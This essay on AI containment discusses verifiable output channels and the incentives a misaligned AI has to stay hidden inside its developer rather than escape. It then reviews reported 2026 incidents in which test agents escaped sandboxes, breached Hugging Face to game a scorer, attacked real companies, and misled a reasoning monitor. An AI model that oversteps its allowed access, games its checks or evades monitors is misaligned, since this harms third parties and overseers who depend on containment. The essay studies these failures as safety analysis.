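Mathematics shows how little usefulness can be lost by making a channel safe. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A person reading one line a second, eight hours a day, would need about 590 days to read it. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

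They didn't have to trust Alpöge or Claude, because a fairly small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Even if Claude had been trying to deceive everyone, its proof would have had to be valid to pass the check.

People still have to check that the computer verified the right statement. Somebody could define the function in the Riemann hypothesis as always equal to 1. That function has no zeros, so the claim that all its interesting zeros lie on a certain line would be trivially true, and Lean would accept the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the formal statement that people had written in this case before anyone had a proof. A mathematician can compare the two statements and the definitions they use, which is far less work than reading 17 million lines.

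Mathematicians have begun to require the check before announcing a result. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI put its whole solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, into the proof checker Lean. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems, published three results that had passed the check and held back another because its check had not finished. The policy of refusing whatever remains unproved therefore delayed one of his results.

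The Riemann example also shows that a wide channel need not be dangerous. The proof's seventeen million lines could hide a very long message, but a laboratory could send them straight to the checking program and show people only whether the proof had passed, which is one bit. If the proof passed, people would know the hypothesis was true without reading anything the AI had written. Mathematicians couldn't learn from the proof, though, because reading it would reopen the wide channel. The checking program would also need to withstand hostile input, because a flaw might let the AI fake a pass or escape through the program.

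Even a correct proof can do harm. It might show how to break encryption that banks rely on, and an AI that chose which theorems to prove could influence what people do next. But if people choose the question and accept only a checked answer, the AI has very little room to pursue its own goals.

Few other products come with this much assurance:

| Output | What people can establish | What stays uncertain |
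|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | The theorem follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| Factors of a large number | Multiplying them gives the number | Almost nothing |
| Delivery timetable | It meets every listed requirement | Whether the list left something out |
| Large program | It passes its tests, and parts may have proofs | What it does in untested cases |
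| Drug | Its effects on the patients in a trial | Rare effects, and harm that appears after the trial |
| Economic policy | What happened after its adoption | What would have happened without it |

Software is the most promising case for moving up the table, because programs are already mathematical objects. The Lean project's website describes how Amazon Web Services checks Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. Engineers write a model of the system in Lean and prove that the model is secure. They then run the model and the software that customers use on the same inputs and compare the results. This gives them a lot of confidence, but the proof covers only the model, and testing is their only evidence that the software matches it.

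Testing is much better at finding accidental bugs than sabotage. Suppose an AI writes a program that misbehaves only when it receives one particular 64-bit number. Trying every possibility at a billion a second would take 585 years. A tester who didn't know the number would almost certainly miss it, while the AI or an accomplice could use it at any time. A proof that the program always behaves correctly would rule out such sabotage, but only if someone could specify correct behavior for everything the program does.

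Drug trials have the same weakness. Patients benefit from many drugs even though no chemist can prove that a drug is safe. But regulators designed trials to catch unintended harm, and a hostile designer could choose a molecule whose harm appears only after the trial ends. That would take an extraordinary understanding of the human body, so the worry applies to systems far more capable than those that designed proteins for Anthropic.

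Random checks help when people can check some answers but not all. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends giving an oracle only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and thoroughly testing perhaps a thousand of its answers. People should pick these at random after the oracle has answered, so that it can't behave well only on the tested ones. If all thousand are right, people can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of its answers are wrong. This is good protection against an oracle that is often wrong, but a test of 1,000 answers has only a 1 per cent chance of catching one that gives a single harmful answer in 100,000.

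### How much valuable work is checkable?

Whether a safe channel can be useful enough depends on how much of the work people want from AI has answers they can check. If checkable work made up 90 per cent of the value, a cautious company could refuse the rest and still have a good business. If it made up 10 per cent, the company and its competitors would be under enormous pressure to accept answers they couldn't check.

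The best results so far come from mathematics, which is a small part of the economy. Much of the work that AI companies promise, such as new medicines, business strategy and better AI, is harder to check. Counting tasks is not enough either, since one cure for cancer could be worth more than a million delivery timetables.

Researchers could measure the share directly by sampling jobs that customers pay AI to do and weighting each by its price. One team would plant faults in some of the finished work, such as a hidden trigger in a program or a misleading assumption in a business plan. A second team would look for them with the time and money that a normal customer would spend on checking. Work in which the second team found nearly all the faults would count as checkable. The result would still depend on how clever the first team was, and a superintelligence might hide faults better than any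 person could. Formal proofs are less vulnerable to this problem, because a sound checker rejects an invalid step however clever the author is.

The share will also change, because AI can now write long formal proofs that used to take experts years. Engineers may soon be able to demand proofs for software that they currently only test. In Tau Ceti, a mathematics project described on the Lean website, people already decide what to prove while AIs write and review the proofs and the kernel checks them. Deciding what to prove is the hardest part to hand over. The requirement for a sorting program fits on one line, but nobody can write an equivalent line for a good economic policy. If people asked the AI to write it, they would again have to trust its answer.

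## What leaving the environment adds, and what the incidents of 2026 show

A misaligned AI inside a large AI company already has most of the resources an escaped one would have to find. It runs on some of the most powerful computers in the world, the company pays for the electricity, and staff give it the code, data and permissions it needs for its work. But the company can also monitor it and turn it off. If the AI left, the company could no longer turn it off, but the AI would lose nearly all of these resources.

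### Staying, hiding and leaving

An AI could also stay on its maker's computers but slip out of sight, so there are three positions to compare:

| | Works openly for its maker | Runs unobserved on its maker's computers | Runs on computers its maker doesn't control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | As much as its maker assigns | A little, taken from a very large supply | Whatever it can rent, steal or get from allies |
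| Access | The tools and permissions its job requires | Much the same, until somebody notices | Only what it took with it |
| Influence over later models | Potentially large, if it helps to build them | Some, through tampering | Almost none |
| Who can turn it off | Its maker, at any time | Its maker, after noticing | Whoever runs the machines, if anyone can find them |
| What happens as newer models arrive | Its maker retires it | A hidden copy may outlast its retirement | It falls behind |

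Influence over later models may be the most valuable thing an AI would give up by leaving. Stix and colleagues worried that an AI doing research inside a company might pass on its goals to its successor. An AI on a rented server can't influence its successor's training. But an AI that stays will eventually be obsolete too, and its goals would outlast it only if it could instil them in another model, which developers can't yet do reliably.

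Some invented numbers illustrate how much computing power is at stake. Suppose that one copy of a model needs 25 chips, in the middle of Goedecke's estimate for Claude Mythos. If the company has a 10 per cent chance each day of discovering a copy hidden inside its systems, the copy lasts ten days on average and gets 250 chip-days. If investigators have a 1 per cent chance each day of finding a copy outside, it lasts 100 days on average and gets 2,500. A model that works openly on 5,000 chips for six months gets about 900,000. It has to spend nearly all of that on its assigned work, but if it could divert 1 per cent to its own ends, it would have about 9,000 chip-days, more than three times what it would get by leaving.

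An unsupervised chip-day may be worth far more to a misaligned AI than a supervised one, so the calculation doesn't prove that staying is better. But it does make it less obvious that an AI's first aim would be to get out, as is usually assumed. The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) recalls the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. A misaligned AI would have a similar reason to stay inside an AI company, where the computing power is.

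### Running unobserved

In May 2026, METR published a study of what new models could get away with inside the companies that made them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to Wiblin, METR concluded that models at all four had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which an AI runs on company computers for purposes the company doesn't share. The motive needn't be sinister, since a model might take extra computing power just to get through a hard task. Models usually have a limited computing budget, and training rewards them for appearing to finish.

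One of METR's testers, David Rein, spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for ways a hostile Claude could do this. Rein found enough unwatched computing power for about one copy of a current model, but expected the company to catch it within days, or weeks at most. Doing anything important takes many actions, and the AI would have to keep its story consistent across billing records, activity logs and everything else an investigator might check. METR also tested Anthropic's best internal models on 32 strategies for getting round the company's monitoring, half of them effective, and the models did little better than guessing at which ones would work. Such poor judgement may be the main protection against anything larger, and, as Wiblin points out, AI companies are working hard to improve their models' judgement.

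Taking the weights would have been harder still at some companies. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people had to approve access to them, so a model acting through one employee's account would have needed to persuade a second person. Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule, and Wiblin knew of none at Meta. All of this describes the spring of 2026. METR intended to repeat the exercise later that year because it expected the answers to change.

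### Leike's argument three years later

Leike expected in 2023 that an escaped model would fall behind. To keep up, it would need many chips and world-class skill in machine learning. If it had that skill and its maker could trust it, the maker could use the same model for the same research with far more chips. An escaped model would more likely find a way to pay its cloud computing bills, quite possibly through crime.

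Much of this argument is stronger in late 2026 than when Leike made it. Models are improving faster, so an escaped copy would be out of date sooner, and other people would catch up with it. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog cites an estimate from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, that the best downloadable models are roughly four to seven months behind closed ones at cyberattacks. After about that long, an escaped model might offer criminals little that they couldn't download for free.

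It is also hard for an escaped copy to earn enough money to keep running. In a test that Wiblin describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days on the internet to make as much money as it could. It made nothing in any of four attempts. Newer models may do better, but a copy would have to do much better to pay for that much hardware.

The argument has weakened in other respects. An escaped model falls behind newer models but keeps the abilities it left with. If it can break into companies this year, it will still be able to break into badly defended ones next year, even if defenders with newer models have closed many of the gaps. Leike also assumed that the maker would keep building better models. A company that discovers a serious incident may well pause its training to improve security, as OpenAI did this summer. If a copy had been loose, each week of the pause would have let it catch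 up a little, and the company would have been under pressure to resume training before it was ready.

The shortage of chips would disappear if a government or a large company hosted the model. Leike's argument is therefore much more convincing for an AI that has escaped and has no outside help than for one that has found a place safe from shutdown.

### An email at lunch

The first widely reported incident of 2026 came to light in April. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Anthropic realised an internal deployment of Mythos had gained unauthorised access when the model emailed one of its researchers, who was having lunch in a park.

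The person who got the email noticed the incident, and the model had done nothing to hide it. Booth doesn't say what the model was working on or whether anybody had asked it to try the boundary. That matters because a model that gets out when told to try has shown ability but not disobedience. The AI escaped in the sense that it reached a network its operators had barred it from, but the email isn't evidence that any weights moved.

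### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an unusually automated attacker had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attacker was a group of its own models.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave each other messages, although they were supposed to work separately. They also reached the internet, which was supposed to be off limits, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers. They took passwords, private code and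 a limited amount of data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some.

OpenAI at first believed that the agents had wanted the answers to the test. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' messages and reasoning and found that they were trying to fool the automatic scorer instead. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents had already worked out how to produce an answer to any task within four hours, but had read that the scorer might reject answers obtained by cheating. About 1,200 agents used the message board that week, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

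One agent called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused to join. Another hesitated over harming a real company, then carried on when a fellow agent posted "GO", which it took for authorisation. The agents influenced each other a great deal through text but made little attempt to influence people. When one suggested writing to the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another objected. Greenblatt found that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer.

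Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems. OpenAI had missed several chances to do so earlier:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board and reaching the internet.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same sort of activity. The people on duty advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
- On 4 July, the agents were so active that they crashed the service they were using to communicate. OpenAI found the break-in, repaired the damage and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents were back on the internet through a different flaw that nobody had known about.

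Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI didn't learn of the breach at Hugging Face until about a week after it happened. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. It made the connection on 20 July, after an alert about agents that had gained control of part of its research network.

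The agents first reached the internet on 26 May, and the alert that finally led OpenAI to stop them came 54 days later, even though they had no plan to stay hidden from staff. This makes Rein's estimate of days or weeks look optimistic, at least for a company whose staff see a warning and don't understand it.

When OpenAI did act, it could do most of what Leike counts as controlling a model. According to the OpenAI technical report, staff shut the research model down by 25 July, restricted access to its weights and moved them into isolated storage. On 29 July they found another version from the same family and shut that down too. OpenAI also paused some training of the models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. These measures would not have stopped a copy running on somebody else's computers.

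### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases found among 141,006 test runs. A further search in August found a fourth case, from January.

In each case, a Claude model was playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which it had to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Its instructions said that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access. It did have access, because Anthropic and the outside company that built the exercises had misunderstood each other.

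- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise, and took information from its database. This happened in four separate runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's passwords to go further into its systems.
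- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying unsuccessfully to abandon its task.

The first two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, notified the victims and later brought in METR to investigate.

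An escaped model would need money to rent a data centre, and Mythos 5 wasn't ready to raise it. When it needed a phone number to open an email account, it tried several ways of getting money for one and failed each time. It got round the problem by using a free email service.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told that nothing was real and arguably had reason to believe it. In its September assessment, Anthropic said it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now thought they had been reckless in pursuing the task and had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that would have required them to stop.

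The evidence for this came partly from replaying the incidents. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in its run and edited what it could see. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did unless they were unmistakable, in which case it stopped. Copies of the model that saw individual results from the incident without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. The research model that had stopped by itself kept attacking in most replays, so its behaviour was less reassuring than it had seemed.

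In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic could not say how well either figure would apply to the real world.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. It also tested whether a newly built AI monitor would have caught the incidents by reading the models' reasoning. The monitor missed Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. This is the closest example in these reports to an AI persuading its gatekeeper, though the gatekeeper was another AI and nothing suggests that Mythos 5 was trying to convince it.

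### What kind of escape each one was

OpenAI's agents escaped in two of the five senses, because they reached a network that was closed to them and ran for days on OpenAI's computers without the right people noticing. Anthropic's models escaped only in the first sense, and only loosely, since they used access that somebody had left open. Anthropic said that in its first three cases Claude neither copied itself out nor deliberately tried to escape. In none of these incidents did anybody release an AI on purpose, or a contained adviser secretly run a company.

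No weights are known to have left. An agent's weights are normally stored on different computers from the sandbox where it runs its code, so breaking out of the sandbox doesn't give it access to them. But OpenAI's agents got deep into its research network, and METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine how far the intrusion went. The public therefore has OpenAI's account, which outside security advisers helped check, but no independent published finding that the weights didn't leave.

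The Hugging Face attack is much better evidence of what an AI can do by staying where it is than of what it could do by escaping. The agents acted on distant servers, but the models behind them ran on OpenAI's chips the whole time, and the agents that drove the attack used an enormous amount of computing power to reason about it. An escaped copy would have had to find that computing power itself.

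A further case fits none of the five senses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so it crossed no boundary that anyone had built. The case counts against the view that the danger starts when an AI escapes.

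### Warning sign or faulty test

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, told Booth that the Hugging Face incident was a wake-up call. If developers can't contain a model this capable, they should expect to do worse with much more powerful ones. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments.

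Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that sandboxes are notoriously insecure and that OpenAI's was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Khlaaf used to audit systems in nuclear plants, which are often physically disconnected from the internet. On this view, the incidents show what happens when companies test hacking ability in a poorly isolated environment without adequate monitoring. Anthropic believes that its own cases would not have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated. OpenAI says that if the monitoring it had in place by late August had been running at the time, it would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

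I think Khlaaf's explanation is right about the causes, particularly in Anthropic's cases, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Containment always depends on people setting it up correctly, and two of the world's richest AI companies didn't. OpenAI had also tested its sandbox, and after it repaired the damage in July, its agents found another way out in about a day. Better engineering would help, but it would have to keep up with models that are getting better at finding flaws.

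These cases support only limited conclusions, because nearly all of them come from tests in which somebody had told a model to break into something, and serious incidents were rare even then. The first three incidents at Anthropic involved six runs, about one in 23,500 of those it initially reviewed. But similar behaviour has also occurred in ordinary work. The reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog describes an OpenAI model that was supposed to post the results of a routine programming task only to the company's chat system. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them publicly instead. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

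The incidents are strong evidence against the first assumption behind the escape premise, that a capable AI starts out reliably contained. They provide very little evidence about whether leaving gives an AI power. OpenAI's agents stole passwords but did not improve their score, and OpenAI shut them down within days. The same reader points out that the attack shows extreme pursuit of a goal during one test, which is very different from a lasting drive for power.

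The incidents also don't show that a channel to people is enough. No operator in these reports let an AI out because of something it wrote, and nobody built anything dangerous on its advice. The agents gained access by exploiting software and, in Anthropic's cases, by using a connection that should not have been there. These models weren't trying to take over, so they had no reason to try persuasion or dangerous advice, but the incidents still add no evidence for the persuasion version or the useful-answer version of the argument.
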